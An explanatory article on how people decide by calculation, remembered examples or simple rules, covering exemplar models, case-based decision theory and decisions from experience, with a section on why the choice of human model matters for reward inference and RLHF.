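# How people decide by remembered examples and simple rules, and what this means for AI systems that model them

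## What a model of human choice has to explain

A model of human choice describes, usually mathematically, how people get from what they know and want to what they pick. Economists use such models to predict what people will buy, psychologists use them to study memory and reasoning, and engineers build them into machines that have to anticipate or serve people. The oldest formal models go back almost three hundred years and treat a choice as a calculation with probabilities. Starting in the 1970s, psychologists led by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky documented many ways in which people break the rules of that calculation. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (Ho and Griffiths, 2021) reviews this history for engineers. Two other accounts compete with the idea that people choose by calculating. In one, people recall similar past cases, and in the other, they apply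 a simple rule to a few facts.

### Three ways to decide about an umbrella

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of someone planning a long walk who has to decide whether to bring an umbrella.

A walker who decides by calculation whether to take an umbrella needs a probability of rain and a number for how good each outcome would be. Suppose a dry walk is worth 10 to her without the umbrella and 8 with it, since carrying it is a nuisance. A rainy walk is worth 0 without the umbrella and 6 with it. If the chance of rain is 30%, taking the umbrella has an expected value of 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 6 = 7.4, and leaving it has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7.0, so she takes it. With these numbers, she should take it whenever the chance of rain is above 25%.

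A walker can also decide from memory, without this arithmetic. She looks at the sky, thinks of a few mornings that looked like this one, and recalls that she came home soaked from two of them. To do this, she needs memories of past walks and some sense of which ones resemble today. Models that judge a new case by its similarity to stored cases are known as exemplar models. A walker who follows a rule needs even less information. If her rule is to take the umbrella when the forecast shows a rain cloud, she needs one fact and has to know where to find it. The length of the walk and how much she minds getting wet don't affect her decision.

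The first walker worked out an expected utility. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is for a particular person. In *Expected Utility and Mathematical Expectation*, Schmeidler and Wakker define the expected utility of an act as the probability of each possible consequence times its utility, summed over all the consequences. Expected value is the same sum with amounts of money in place of utilities.

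A gamble's expected value can be far from what people would pay for it, as an old puzzle about a coin game shows. The player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and wins 2 ducats if the first heads comes on the first toss, 4 if on the second, 8 if on the third, and so on. Each possible ending adds 1 ducat to the expected value (½ × 2, ¼ × 4, ⅛ × 8), so the total is infinite, yet hardly anyone would pay much to play. In *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1738), Bernoulli argued that nobody can measure the worth of a risk without considering its utility, and that a poor man generally gets more utility than a rich man from the same gain. If the utility of a prize is its logarithm, and we ignore what the player already owns, the game is worth the same as a guaranteed 4 ducats.

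Expected utility is still the prevailing theory of how people ought to choose. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on its rivals, lists four standing challenges to it: infinite values, goods that resist comparison, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk. Whether the theory also describes how people actually choose is a separate, empirical question.

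### Acting as if one calculated

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved that anyone whose choices obey a certain set of axioms behaves as if they assigned probabilities to events and picked the option with the highest expected utility. *Humans as intuitive classifiers* (Erev and Marx, 2023) retells his example of a cook making an omelette. The cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and is deciding whether to add a sixth, which may be rotten. The decision depends on how likely that is. People who make omelettes rarely think about this probability, but they act as if they had a belief about it.

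Catching a baseball shows the same gap between result and process. The biologist Richard Dawkins wrote that a player catching a ball behaves as if he had solved a set of differential equations for its path. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) reply in *Homo Heuristicus* that there is no evidence of brains doing this, and that experiments show players relying on much simpler methods. Once the ball is high in the air, the player can fix his gaze on it, start running, and adjust his speed so that the angle of his gaze stays constant. This brings him to where the ball comes down without his having to compute the spot or consider wind, spin or initial velocity. A model in which he solves the equations may still predict quite well where he will end up. But it would wrongly predict that he could still get there if something blocked his view halfway, because a player who steers by the angle has to keep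 seeing the ball.

The walkers differ in the same way. Suppose one calculates and another follows the rule "take the umbrella when the forecast puts rain above 25%". With the numbers given earlier, they make identical choices all year, so we couldn't tell them apart by their choices. If both then get a lighter umbrella, which makes every walk with it worth 1.5 more, the calculating walker should start carrying it whenever the chance of rain is above about 6%. The rule follower will still leave it at home when the chance is 10% or 20%, until she changes her rule. A walker who relies on memory would probably shift gradually, as she accumulates memories of easier walks.

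How much it matters whether a model gets the mechanism right depends on what the model is for. Ho and Griffiths say that a model engineers can use should predict accurately and generalize to new situations, and they suggest that the exact mechanism may matter less to an engineer than either. That seems right for situations close to those already observed. The mechanism matters more in new situations, because it determines which changes a person will respond to. In *As-if behavioral economics*, Berg and Gigerenzer (2010) object more strongly that behavioural economists promised more realism and then added parameters to fit people's decisions without describing how people reach them. The same objection applies to simple rules. A rule that reproduces someone's choices is only an as-if model until there is separate evidence that she follows it, such as a record of which facts she looked up.

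### Cues, and questions without a right answer

People who decide by memory or by a rule rely on cues, which are features of an option that they use to judge or choose it. Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, studied cues with questions such as whether Hamburg or Cologne has the larger population. They collected nine yes-or-no cues for each of the 83 German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, including whether the city has a football team in the top league.

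When one city has such a team and the other does not, the city with the team is larger in 87% of pairs. That percentage is the cue's validity. In general, a cue's validity is the proportion of pairs in which it points to the right option, counting only the pairs where it distinguishes between the two. A cue with a validity of 50% is no better than a coin toss, and whether a city was in the former East Germany has a validity of 51%. A cue with high validity can still be of little use if it rarely distinguishes between the options. Being the national capital has a validity of 100% but distinguishes only 2% of the pairs, while having a university has a validity of just 71% but distinguishes about half of them.

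A person comparing two cities on nine cues could weight each cue by its importance and add up the results. She could instead count the cues that favor each city, or use take-the-best, a heuristic that decides by the most valid cue on which the cities differ.

A judgement, such as which of two cities is larger, has a correct answer, whereas a preference, such as which of two flats to rent, has none outside the person choosing. Anyone can use a census to check which of these methods gets more answers right about city sizes, but there is no similar check for preferences. Gigerenzer and Goldstein (2011), in *The recognition heuristic*, point out that psychologists who studied preferences therefore measured simple rules against the weighing and adding of all the information. By that standard, a simple rule could save effort but could never be more accurate. Researchers had to study judgements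 to find out whether a simple rule sometimes does better.

Many everyday choices depend on both a judgement and a preference. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella judges how likely it is to rain and also has a preference about getting wet. An observer who sees only the final choice sees the combined effect of the two.

### Why an AI system needs a human model

That mixture is a practical problem for anyone who builds an AI system to act on a person's behalf. It is hard to write down everything someone wants, so designers often let the system work it out from what the person does. This is called reward inference, because the system estimates a reward function, which assigns each outcome a number for how good it is for that person. To infer wants from behaviour, the system needs a human model, which is an assumption about how wants produce behaviour.

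*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats nearly every kind of human behaviour a robot can learn from as a choice from a set of options. When a person picks the better of two robot movements, the robot knows both options. When she switches the robot off, she chooses stopping over whatever it was about to do, and the robot can learn from that too. But the system often has to guess what the options were. A renter may take the first flat that meets her minimum standard, a strategy the economist Herbert Simon named satisficing. A system that models her as comparing every flat in town will infer that she likes this one best, even though she never saw most of the others.

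*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that a system could not avoid the assumption by observing more behaviour. The paper describes a person by two unknowns, a reward function and a "planner" that turns the reward into behaviour and contains all of the person's skill and bias. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. Even complete knowledge of a man's behaviour therefore could not settle why he keeps leaving his umbrella at home. He may dislike carrying it more than he dislikes rain, or he may hate rain and be forgetful. He may even want the exact opposite of what he seems to want and be perfectly bad at getting it.

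Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, the usual remedy in science, fails here. The perverse explanation is about as simple as the sensible one, because it only reverses the sign of both the planner and the reward. Some explanations are simpler than either, for instance that the man wants nothing and just behaves this way. So the designer has to add an assumption about the planner that cannot be derived from the observations.

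### Noisy rationality

The usual assumption is noisy rationality, also known as Boltzmann rationality: people choose better options more often, with random error. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes it as the most popular model of random error in reward inference. The probability that a person picks an option is proportional to exp(β × reward), so that

P(option) = exp(β × reward of that option) / sum of exp(β × reward) over all the options.

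The exponential function makes every term positive, and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1. For two options A and B the formula reduces to

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (reward of A − reward of B))).

Only the difference in reward matters here, so adding 100 to both rewards changes nothing. When β is 1, this is the Bradley-Terry model, named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who described it in a 1952 paper. In that model, the log odds of choosing A over B equal the difference in their rewards.

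The first walker's two options scored 7.4 and 7.0, a difference of 0.4. If those scores serve as the rewards, she takes the umbrella 60% of the time when β is 1, 88% when β is 5, and 50% when β is 0. As β increases, her chance of picking the better option approaches 100%. β therefore measures how reliably a person's choices follow her rewards, and researchers often call it the rationality parameter. Jeon and colleagues also derive the formula from a weaker assumption, that a person on average settles for an option within some margin of the best, with a wider margin giving a lower β.

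A β of 5 with a reward difference of 0.4 gives the same 88% as a β of 1 with a difference of 2, so nobody can tell from the choices alone whether a person is careful with mild preferences or erratic with strong ones. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that estimating β requires a known reward function to calibrate against.

Reward inference runs the formula backwards using Bayes' rule, which revises probabilities in light of evidence. Suppose a system assigns equal probability to two kinds of walker: one for whom taking the umbrella is better by 0.4, and one for whom leaving it is better by 0.4. It then observes a woman taking her umbrella. If the system assumes a β of 5, the probability that she is the first kind rises from 50% to 88%, and a second observation raises it to 98%. If it assumes a β of 1, the same two observations raise the probability only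 to 69%, so the conclusion depends on the assumed model of human choice as well as on the evidence.

The two-option form has become important because companies use it to train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators compare pairs of responses, and developers fit a reward model, a program that scores responses, to those comparisons. The language model then learns to produce responses that score well. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the fitting uses the same statistics as the binary logit model, a standard tool in economics for estimating preferences from observed choices. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) observes that developers typically keep β fixed across annotators and comparisons. This treats every departure from the rewards as uniform noise, even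 where a shared bias pushes most people the same way.

Few people who use the Bradley-Terry model think it describes what goes on in an annotator's head. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) presents it as deliberately minimal, with no claim that human values are literally a single number. It is an as-if model, so the question is where it stops fitting people's choices.

A renter might take the cheaper of two flats if the rents differ by more than £50, and the larger one otherwise. Flat A costs £900 and has 40 square metres, B costs £940 and has 50, and C costs £980 and has 60. She takes B over A and C over B, because the rents differ by only £40, but A over C, because A is £80 cheaper. Under noisy rationality, an option that wins more than half the time must have the higher reward, so B would need a higher reward than A, C than B, and A than C. No three numbers can satisfy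 this, whatever the value of β. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), human preferences do form such cycles when different attributes dominate different comparisons.

This raises two separate questions. One is whether people decide by remembered cases, by simple rules, or by something close to calculation with probabilities. The other is how much it matters if an AI system assumes the wrong process. If people's mistakes in pursuing their rewards were random, a system that treated them as noise would need more observations but might still infer those rewards correctly. A person who makes the same mistake every time is harder to interpret, because the system can take the mistake for something she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that repeated errors of this kind distort the inference. Problems can arise even with simulated people who fit the formula exactly. In *The Effect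 of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), assuming too high a β, or rationality level, for an imperfect chooser led to poor estimates of the reward.

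## Judging a new case by its similarity to remembered ones

Psychologists developed the memory account mostly by studying how people learn categories. A child who has seen some dogs and cats can tell whether a new animal is a dog or a cat without being given a definition. By the 1970s many researchers thought that people do this by averaging. In Posner and Keele's 1968 version, the dogs a child has seen leave her with an impression of a typical dog, called a prototype, and she judges new animals by how similar they are to it.

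In exemplar models, the child compares the new animal with her exemplars, the individual dogs and cats she remembers, rather than with an average. Medin and Schaffer (1978), in *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, called this "a device for reasoning by analogy".

Medin and Schaffer had to explain two findings that seemed to require prototypes. People who learn a category from examples can classify its prototype, which they have never seen, about as well as the examples. They also forget the examples faster than the prototype. Medin and Schaffer argued that a prototype usually resembles more of the stored cases than any other item does, so memories of those cases are enough to classify it well. They explained the difference in forgetting by assuming that memories become less distinct with time. A studied case then loses the advantage of exactly matching its own memory, which a new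 case never had. In their first experiment, ratings on a six-point scale of correctness and confidence fell over a week from 5.3 to 4.4 for cards people had studied, but only from 3.9 to 3.8 for new cards. The new cards had little room to fall because they started near the chance level of 3.5, but the difference remained when Medin and Schaffer included only the new cards that people had sorted clearly better than chance.

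### From stored cases to a choice

In Medin and Schaffer's theory, the context model, a person remembers each case along with its category, though the memory may be incomplete. For example, someone who suspects that all the red cards belong together may remember a card's colour and forget its shape.

A new case then brings similar cases to mind. The model computes the similarity between two cases by multiplying together one number for each cue. The number is 1 if the cases match on that cue and between 0 and 1 if they don't, with a lower number the more the difference stands out. Medin and Schaffer defend multiplying with the example of a mannequin, which resembles a human in many ways but which nobody takes for one. If the numbers were added, the many matches would outweigh the one mismatch, whereas multiplying by a number near 0 brings the whole product near 0.

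Multiplying also gives close matches a lot of influence. If each mismatch multiplies similarity by 0.3, a memory that differs on one cue and another that differs on three have a combined similarity of 0.3 + 0.027 = 0.327. Two memories that each differ on two cues have a combined similarity of only 0.18, although the average number of mismatches is the same.

The last step is the choice rule:

P(category A) = summed similarity to the stored A cases / summed similarity to all stored cases.

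Suppose a person has learned six cards that vary on four yes-or-no cues. The A cards are 1111, 1110 and 0001, and the B cards are 0000, 0011 and 1100. She now sees 0101. If each mismatch multiplies similarity by 0.3, the new card's similarities to the A cards are 0.09, 0.027 and 0.3, and its similarity to each B card is 0.09. The model divides the total for the A cards by the total for all six, which gives a probability of 0.417 / 0.687, or 61%, that she will answer A. This is mostly because the new card is so close to 0001. A person who weighted the cues equally and compared the new card only with the prototypes, 1111 and 0000, would have to guess, because it differs from each on two cues.

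In 1986 the psychologist Robert Nosofsky extended the model to cues that vary by degree, such as length or brightness. His version is the generalized context model. Devraj, Griffiths and Zhang (2024), in *Reconciling categorization and memory via environmental statistics*, give a common form of it. The distance between a new case and a stored one is

distance = w₁ × |difference on cue 1| + w₂ × |difference on cue 2| + …

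The weights w describe how a person divides her attention among the cues, and they add up to 1. Similarity then falls exponentially with distance:

similarity = exp(−c × distance).

A higher c makes similarity fall faster, so that only very close memories count. The choice rule stays the same, and the similarities on each cue are still multiplied together, because the exponential of a sum is the product of the exponentials. With three equally weighted yes-or-no cues and a c of 4.8, one mismatch gives a similarity of about 0.2, two give 0.04 and three give 0.008.

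The attention weights make the model very flexible. If a person puts all her weight on one cue, only that cue affects similarity, and her choices will look much like those of someone who follows a one-cue rule. This is one reason researchers need specially designed experiments to tell the two strategies apart.

*Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality* uses the same sums to explain why things seem familiar. The greater an item's total similarity to everything in memory, the more likely people are to think they have seen it before. Medin and Schaffer had already found a pattern like this. People correctly called a new card new 38% of the time when it closely resembled two of the cards they had studied, but only 24% of the time when it closely resembled four.

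### Estimating a number

People often have to judge an amount, such as a price or a delay, and the model needs only a small change to cover this. Each remembered case has a number instead of a category, and the estimate is the average of those numbers, weighted by each case's similarity to the new one.

Take a commuter who wonders how late her train will be. She remembers three trains, which were 10, 20 and 6 minutes late. The first differs from today's train on one cue (it ran on a different weekday, say), the second on two and the third on three. If each mismatch multiplies similarity by 0.2, the weights are 0.2, 0.04 and 0.008, and

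estimate = (0.2 × 10 + 0.04 × 20 + 0.008 × 6) / (0.2 + 0.04 + 0.008) = 2.848 / 0.248 ≈ 11.5 minutes.

The plain average of the three is 12 minutes, almost the same as the weighted estimate, but the weighted estimate depends mostly on the closest memory, which has 81% of the total weight. If the third train had been an hour late, the plain average would have risen to 30 minutes and the weighted estimate only to about 13.

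A weighted average also lies between the lowest and highest values that go into it, so this commuter can't predict a delay of more than 20 minutes until she has lived through one, however bad the conditions. Someone who has worked out a rule, such as five extra minutes for every inch of snow, can predict a longer delay without having experienced one. Researchers have used this difference to test whether people rely on rules or on examples.

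### Exemplars against averages

Most category experiments can't distinguish exemplar models from prototype models, because the two predict nearly the same answers. Medin and Schaffer therefore designed categories with two cards to compare, where the card closer to its category's prototype closely resembled fewer cards in its own category and more in the other.

In their second experiment, 32 people learned to sort nine cards into two categories, A and B. Each card showed one or two shapes, which were triangles or circles, large or small, and red or green. The features typical of each category varied from person to person, but suppose that the typical A card, or prototype, would show two large red triangles. The key comparison was between two A cards. One showed a single large red triangle, which matches the prototype on three of the four features. The other showed a single large red circle,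 which matches it on only two. Prototype models predict that people will learn the triangle card at least as easily as the circle card, however they weight the features.

The context model generally predicts the opposite. The circle differs by one feature from two other A cards and by more than one from every B card. The triangle differs by one feature from one other A card and two B cards, so it is likely to remind people of the wrong category. While learning, people made an average of 4.9 errors on the triangle and 3.3 on the circle, a difference too large to attribute to chance. In a later test without feedback, they put the triangle in the right category 78% of the time and the circle 88%. The fitted context model gave 79% and 94%.

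The later test supported the model less strongly than the errors during learning did. People's ratings of the two cards in that test differed in the predicted direction, but not reliably. Across all the cards in the test, the model's predicted order correlated with the observed order at 0.81, compared with 0.79 for a general model that adds up cues one by one and includes prototype models as a special case. For errors during learning, the correlations were 0.99 and 0.81.

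Medin and Schaffer repeated the design with drawn faces, which people found harder. People averaged 5.5 errors on the face closer to the prototype and 4.2 on the one further from it. This again favoured the exemplar account, but the difference was reliable only among the 14 of 32 people who mastered the task. All 14 also responded faster to the face further from the prototype.

The main objection to these experiments is that they encourage people to memorise. The textbook chapter *Theories of Concept Representation* points out that people in them usually see a handful of items over and over, whereas in everyday life people rarely study individual squirrels or chairs. The psychologists J. David Smith and John Paul Minda added in 1998 that the categories in many of these experiments are poorly differentiated. People have little reason to form an average of a category whose members have little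 in common. Smith and Minda also tracked people throughout learning and found that a prototype model fitted their answers better early on, while an exemplar model fitted better by the end.

Devraj and colleagues suspected that the exemplar model's late advantage came from the way experimenters repeat their items. Outside the laboratory, something you have not come across for a long time is less likely to turn up again, and memory for particular items fades accordingly. In a typical experiment, however, every item keeps coming back at the same rate. The researchers had 120 people learn to sort 14 nonsense words, such as "gafuzi", into two categories over 616 trials. Half saw every word once in each block of 14 trials, while the other half saw each word often at first and then less and less. The exemplar model's advantage grew over time with even repetition, as Smith and Minda had found, but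 shrank with the more realistic schedule.

In *Recency is sufficient for reconciling categorisation and memory*, Hutchinson, Little and Osth (2026) defend the exemplar account. They point to work showing that exemplars alone can produce the early pattern that Smith and Minda took for prototype use, and they argue that the recency of memories is enough to explain the rest. The first claim is mathematically plausible because, when memories are still indistinct (a low c), a new case is about equally similar to many stored ones, and adding up those similarities gives nearly the same answer as comparing the case with their average. A better fit for the prototype model is then weak evidence that people have stored a prototype. The psychologist Douglas Hintzman showed in 1986 that a memory system storing only separate traces can produce something like a prototype at retrieval.

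The complaint about artificial materials has led to experiments with natural ones. In *Tests of an exemplar-memory model of classification learning*, Nosofsky, Sanders and McDaniel taught novices to sort pictures of rocks into scientific categories. The textbook's other point, that people learn a good deal about categories from general statements, is harder to answer. Hintzman assumed that people store such statements in the same memory as everything else, but he limited his theory to learning by example.

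A good fit does not establish the mechanism either. In 2017, Ashby and Rosedahl described a model in which training changes the strength of connections between neurons in the sensory cortex and the striatum, a region deep in the brain, but creates no new memory representations. The model's quantitative predictions are identical to those of exemplar theory, so people may classify as if they were consulting stored cases without storing any. The experiments give good evidence that particular past cases influence a judgement beyond what their average would explain, but much weaker evidence that a person calls those cases to mind.

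### Choosing by past results

Classifying a card and deciding what to do are different tasks, since a decision also depends on how much a person likes the results. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler dealt with this in 1995 in their case-based decision theory. In this theory a case has three parts: a problem, the act a person chose, and the result. Pape and Kurtz (2013), in *Evaluating Case-based Decision Theory*, give the formula for the value of an act a in a new problem p:

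value of a = sum, over remembered cases in which she chose a, of s(p, q) × (u(r) − H).

Here q is the remembered problem, s(p, q) is its similarity to the present problem p, r is the result and u(r) is its utility. H is the aspiration level, the utility a person regards as good enough. Results with utility above H count in favour of an act, and those with utility below H count against it. The formula contains no probabilities. The person picks the act with the highest total, and an act she has never tried gets 0.

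The walker could use this formula to decide from memory whether to take her umbrella. The utilities are still 10 for a dry walk without the umbrella, 0 for a wet walk without it and 6 for a wet walk with it. She remembers leaving it at home on a very similar morning (similarity 0.8) and getting soaked, and leaving it on a rather different morning (0.3) when it stayed dry. She also remembers taking it on a somewhat similar morning (0.5) when it rained. With an aspiration level of 5, leaving it scores 0.8 × (0 − 5) + 0.3 × (10 − 5) = −2.5 and taking it scores 0.5 × (6 − 5) = 0.5, so she takes it.

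If her aspiration level is 7, the scores are −4.7 and −0.5. Both are now below 0, so she will prefer something she has never tried, such as going by bus. The aspiration level determines whether a person sticks with what she knows or tries something new. In this way the theory resembles Simon's satisficing, with the person using her memory to estimate what is good enough.

Pape and Kurtz tested the theory on a standard set of six classification problems that Roger Shepard and colleagues introduced in 1961. In each problem, people sort eight objects, which differ in shape, colour and size, into two groups of four. People learn fastest when one feature determines the group, next fastest when a combination of two features does, and slowest when they need all three.

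Pape and Kurtz wrote a program that chooses by the formula and compared its error rates with people's over 25 blocks of trials on each problem. The program came closest to the human data with an aspiration level of 0.8, which corresponds to a target of 80% correct because a correct answer was worth 1 and a wrong one 0. It roughly reproduced the order of difficulty and the speed of learning seen in people, with an error close to that of leading psychological models. It matched people less well on the hardest problem, which they continued to find harder than the others, while the program's performance on it caught up with its performance on the rest.

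With perfect memory, the program learned much faster than people do. It never made more than ten mistakes, and it made none after the first 16 trials. Pape and Kurtz slowed it to human speed by giving each stored case only a 70% chance of being recalled at each decision. They also had to let it learn which features to weight most heavily. But when the objects differed in hue, brightness and saturation, which people find hard to separate, the program matched people better without that ability.

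The program also fitted better when it added up past results than when it averaged them. Adding favors familiar acts, since one that has turned out slightly above the aspiration level ten times can beat one that turned out very well once. However, Pape and Kurtz chose the program's settings to fit averages over many people, and they say they have not uncovered how anyone's mind works.

They also report a study of housing prices by Gabrielle Gayer and colleagues, which suggests that whether people rely on past cases or rules depends on the setting. Similarity to past cases explained rents better, while rules explained sale prices better. Gayer and colleagues had expected this because buyers think about reselling, and a rule is easier to explain to the next buyer.

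### Why cleaned-up examples teach better

If people recall only some of their memories at each decision, it matters which examples they learn from. Giguère and Love (2013), in *Limits in decision making arise from limits in memory retrieval*, found that people did better on a realistic test after training on an idealised version of the material than after training on the actual material. In one task, predicting baseball games, some participants learned from actual results, in which the weaker team sometimes wins, and others from idealised results in which the likelier winner always won. According to Medical Xpress (2013), training of this kind could bring people close to the accuracy of a statistical program.

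People who predict from a few remembered examples can learn more from false results than from true ones. Suppose one team beats another in 70% of games, and a fan predicts the next winner from a single game she happens to recall. She picks the stronger team 70% of the time and is right in 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of cases. If she recalls three games and goes with the majority, she is right about 61% of the time. If she could recall every game, she would always pick the stronger team and be right 70% of the time. If she instead learns from idealised results, in which the stronger team wins every game, she can reach 70% by recalling just one.

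Retrieval is also selective, because a new case mostly brings similar ones to mind. Cases near the border between two categories therefore cause the most errors, since they resemble cases on the other side. Giguère and Love found that statistically optimal computer classifiers reproduced the human pattern when they also had to sample from memory selectively and at random.

Patil, Kopeć and colleagues turned this explanation into a prediction in *Optimal Teaching for Limited-Capacity Human Learners* (2014). They used a version of the generalized context model that raises each category's total similarity to a power γ before comparing the two. A low γ represents a learner who decides after recalling few memories. They fitted the model to Giguère and Love's participants, which gave a γ of 4.8, and used ten times that value, 48, to represent a learner with nearly unlimited recall. If one category's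 total similarity is 10% higher than the other's, the first learner chooses it 61% of the time and the second 99%.

They then had a computer search for the 20 examples that would teach each of these learners best. The task was to sort lines into two categories by length, and lines near the middle could belong to either. For the learner with limited recall, the best examples were two tight clusters far from the border. For the learner with nearly unlimited recall, many sets worked equally well, including one with all its lines close to the border. The model predicted these error rates on the test, where no learner could get below 21.6%:

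| Training examples | Limited recall | Nearly unlimited recall |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters far from the border | 24.5% | 21.6% |
| Spread out evenly | 26.1% | 21.6% |
| Clusters close to the border | 39.7% | 21.6% |
| Random, with realistic feedback | 33.2% | 26.2% |

Patil and colleagues trained 600 people, each on one of these sets. People did best with the distant clusters and the evenly spread lines, with no reliable difference between the two. They did worse with the random examples and worst with the clusters close to the border. Limited recall predicts this order, except for the near tie between the top two sets. Poor eyesight can't explain why people struggled near the border, because 97% of participants could tell which of the two closest lines was longer when they saw them side by side.

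Clean feedback is also not enough on its own, since people learned less from the border clusters, whose labels were perfectly consistent, than from random lines with inconsistent labels. This fits the idea that people confuse similar memories when they recall them. An anonymous reviewer for the NIPS conference objected that the experiment compared the idealised sets only with the random one, and so could not show that idealising is the best strategy. The reviewer added that in natural tasks a teacher may not know how ambiguous each example is.

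Idealised training probably has a drawback as well. A fan who has only seen favourites win will pick winners well, but she can't judge from memory how often favourites lose, and she would need to know that to decide how much to bet.

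## Choosing by recalling a few past outcomes

A fan who bets on an underdog without being told the odds has to rely on the games she has seen. Psychologists call this a decision from experience, because she learned the possible outcomes and how often each occurs by observing them. In a decision from description, someone states the outcomes and the odds.

People can choose differently depending on how they learned the same facts. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) gives the example of parents deciding whether to vaccinate a child against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis. The parents can look up the risk of a seizure afterwards, which is about 1 in 14,000. Their doctor may know the figure too, but she has also seen many vaccinated children, probably none of whom had a seizure, so she may worry less about the risk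 than they do.

### Reading the odds and seeing the outcomes

Hertwig and colleagues gave 100 students in Haifa choices such as a 10% chance of 32 points or 3 points for sure. Half the students read the odds on a screen. The others saw only two buttons, and each press showed them one outcome drawn at random from that option. Pressing cost nothing, and they could press as often as they liked before choosing one button for a final draw for money. Each student faced three of the six problems, so every percentage below comes from 25 people. The option listed first always has the higher expected value.

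| First option | Second option | Chose the first after reading the odds | Chose the first after pressing buttons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of 4 | 3 for sure | 36% | 88% |
| 20% chance of 4 | 25% chance of 3 | 64% | 44% |
| Lose 3 for sure | 10% chance of losing 32 | 64% | 28% |
| Lose 3 for sure | 80% chance of losing 4 | 28% | 56% |
| 10% chance of 32 | 3 for sure | 48% | 20% |
| 2.5% chance of 32 | 25% chance of 3 | 64% | 12% |

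Students who pressed buttons were less attracted by an unlikely win, and less deterred by an unlikely disappointment, than students who read the odds. Researchers call this difference the description-experience gap. Among the students who pressed buttons, 20% took the 10% chance of 32, compared with 48% of those who read the odds. The 80% chance of 4, where the unlikely outcome is getting nothing, was taken by 88% of those who pressed buttons and 36% of those who read the odds. The two groups differed by 36 percentage points on average, and only the difference in the second row was small enough to be due to chance.

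The readers' choices mostly fit prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979 to describe choices with stated odds. In that theory, people give unlikely outcomes more weight than their probabilities warrant. The students who pressed buttons chose as if they gave unlikely outcomes less weight than warranted.

### What five memories can do

Most students stopped pressing early. The median was 15 presses for the two buttons together. In the problem with the 10% chance of 32, 18 of the 25 students never saw a 32, so as far as they knew, that button paid nothing.

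Someone who has seen hundreds of outcomes can be in the same position if she recalls only a few of them when she chooses. Suppose she recalls five past outcomes of the gamble at random and compares their average with the sure 3. The chance that none of the five is a win is 0.9⁵, or 59%, and then she takes the 3. If she recalls even one win, the average is at least 32 / 5 = 6.4 and she takes the gamble. So she gambles only 41% of the time, although the gamble's expected value is 3.2.

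The 80% chance of 4 also has an expected value of 3.2. Five memories of it average more than 3 whenever at least four are wins, which happens 74% of the time. Using the same method, the woman therefore avoids one gamble and seeks out another with the same expected value, without distorting any probability. Her memories represent the gamble fairly on average, but a small sample usually contains too few rare events and occasionally far too many.

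Recalling a few more outcomes would not help her much. She takes the 10% gamble 65% of the time with ten memories, but only 30% of the time with eleven, because a single win then averages 2.9, which is less than the sure 3. Because the gamble is only slightly better on average and its outcomes vary so much, she would need nearly 4,000 memories to choose it 90% of the time.

A small sample also makes the choice feel easier than it is. With five memories, the gamble seems to be worth either nothing or at least 6.4, never close to 3. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) found the same effect in the records of many experiments. The averages people saw for their two options typically differed by about 40%, while the expected values in the described problems differed by 19%. This may be one reason people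 stop looking so soon.

### When the sample is accurate

Wulff and colleagues combined experiments in which more than 6,000 people made over 70,000 choices. The gap averaged 9.7 percentage points, but it was about 20 points when one option was certain and nearly disappeared when both were risky. The gap is therefore clearest in the original experiment's problems that included a sure option.

People who could decide when to stop took a median of 20 draws, and in 36% of cases they missed at least one possible outcome. Wulff and colleagues consider such sampling error the largest cause of the gap. To see whether it was the only cause, they selected the cases in which people had seen an outcome about as often as its true probability implied (within a tenth of that probability). The gap remained in five of the six problems with enough such cases.

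Memory can explain the remainder, since a person who has seen an accurate sample may still recall only part of it. But Klingebiel and Zhu attribute part of the gap to statistical confidence, because a sample, unlike a stated probability, leaves people in some doubt about which option is better, and they respond to that doubt. It is also unclear whether people underweight the rare events they have seen. Among the analyses that Wulff and colleagues reviewed, 12 found that people gave rare events less weight than their experienced frequency warranted, and 14 found that people gave them more.

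### From stored outcomes to a choice

Psychologists have built several models of how people use remembered outcomes to make choices. One of them, instance-based learning theory, which Cleotilde Gonzalez and colleagues developed, describes this process in three steps. An instance is a type of outcome paired with the option that produced it, such as "32 from the left button".

Each instance has an activation, which is higher the more often and the more recently the person has met it:

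activation = ln(sum over past occurrences of age^(−d)) + noise.

The age of an occurrence is how long ago it happened, and a higher d makes memories fade faster. The chance of retrieving an instance then depends on its activation relative to the others for the same option:

P(retrieve i) = exp(activation of i / τ) / sum of exp(activation / τ) over the option's instances,

where a higher τ makes retrieval more random. Finally, the person blends the outcomes into one value by multiplying each by its retrieval probability and adding up the results. She chooses the option with the highest blended value.

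Suppose someone has pressed the gamble's button 1, 4, 9 and 16 draws ago, and won 32 only on the press 9 draws ago. With d at 0.5, τ at 1 and no noise, the win has a strength of 9^(−0.5) = 0.33, and the three presses that won nothing have a combined strength of 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75. The chance of retrieving the win is therefore 0.33 / 2.08 = 16%, and the gamble's blended value is 5.1. If the win had come on their latest press instead, the blended value would be 15.4, even though the average outcome is 8 in both cases.

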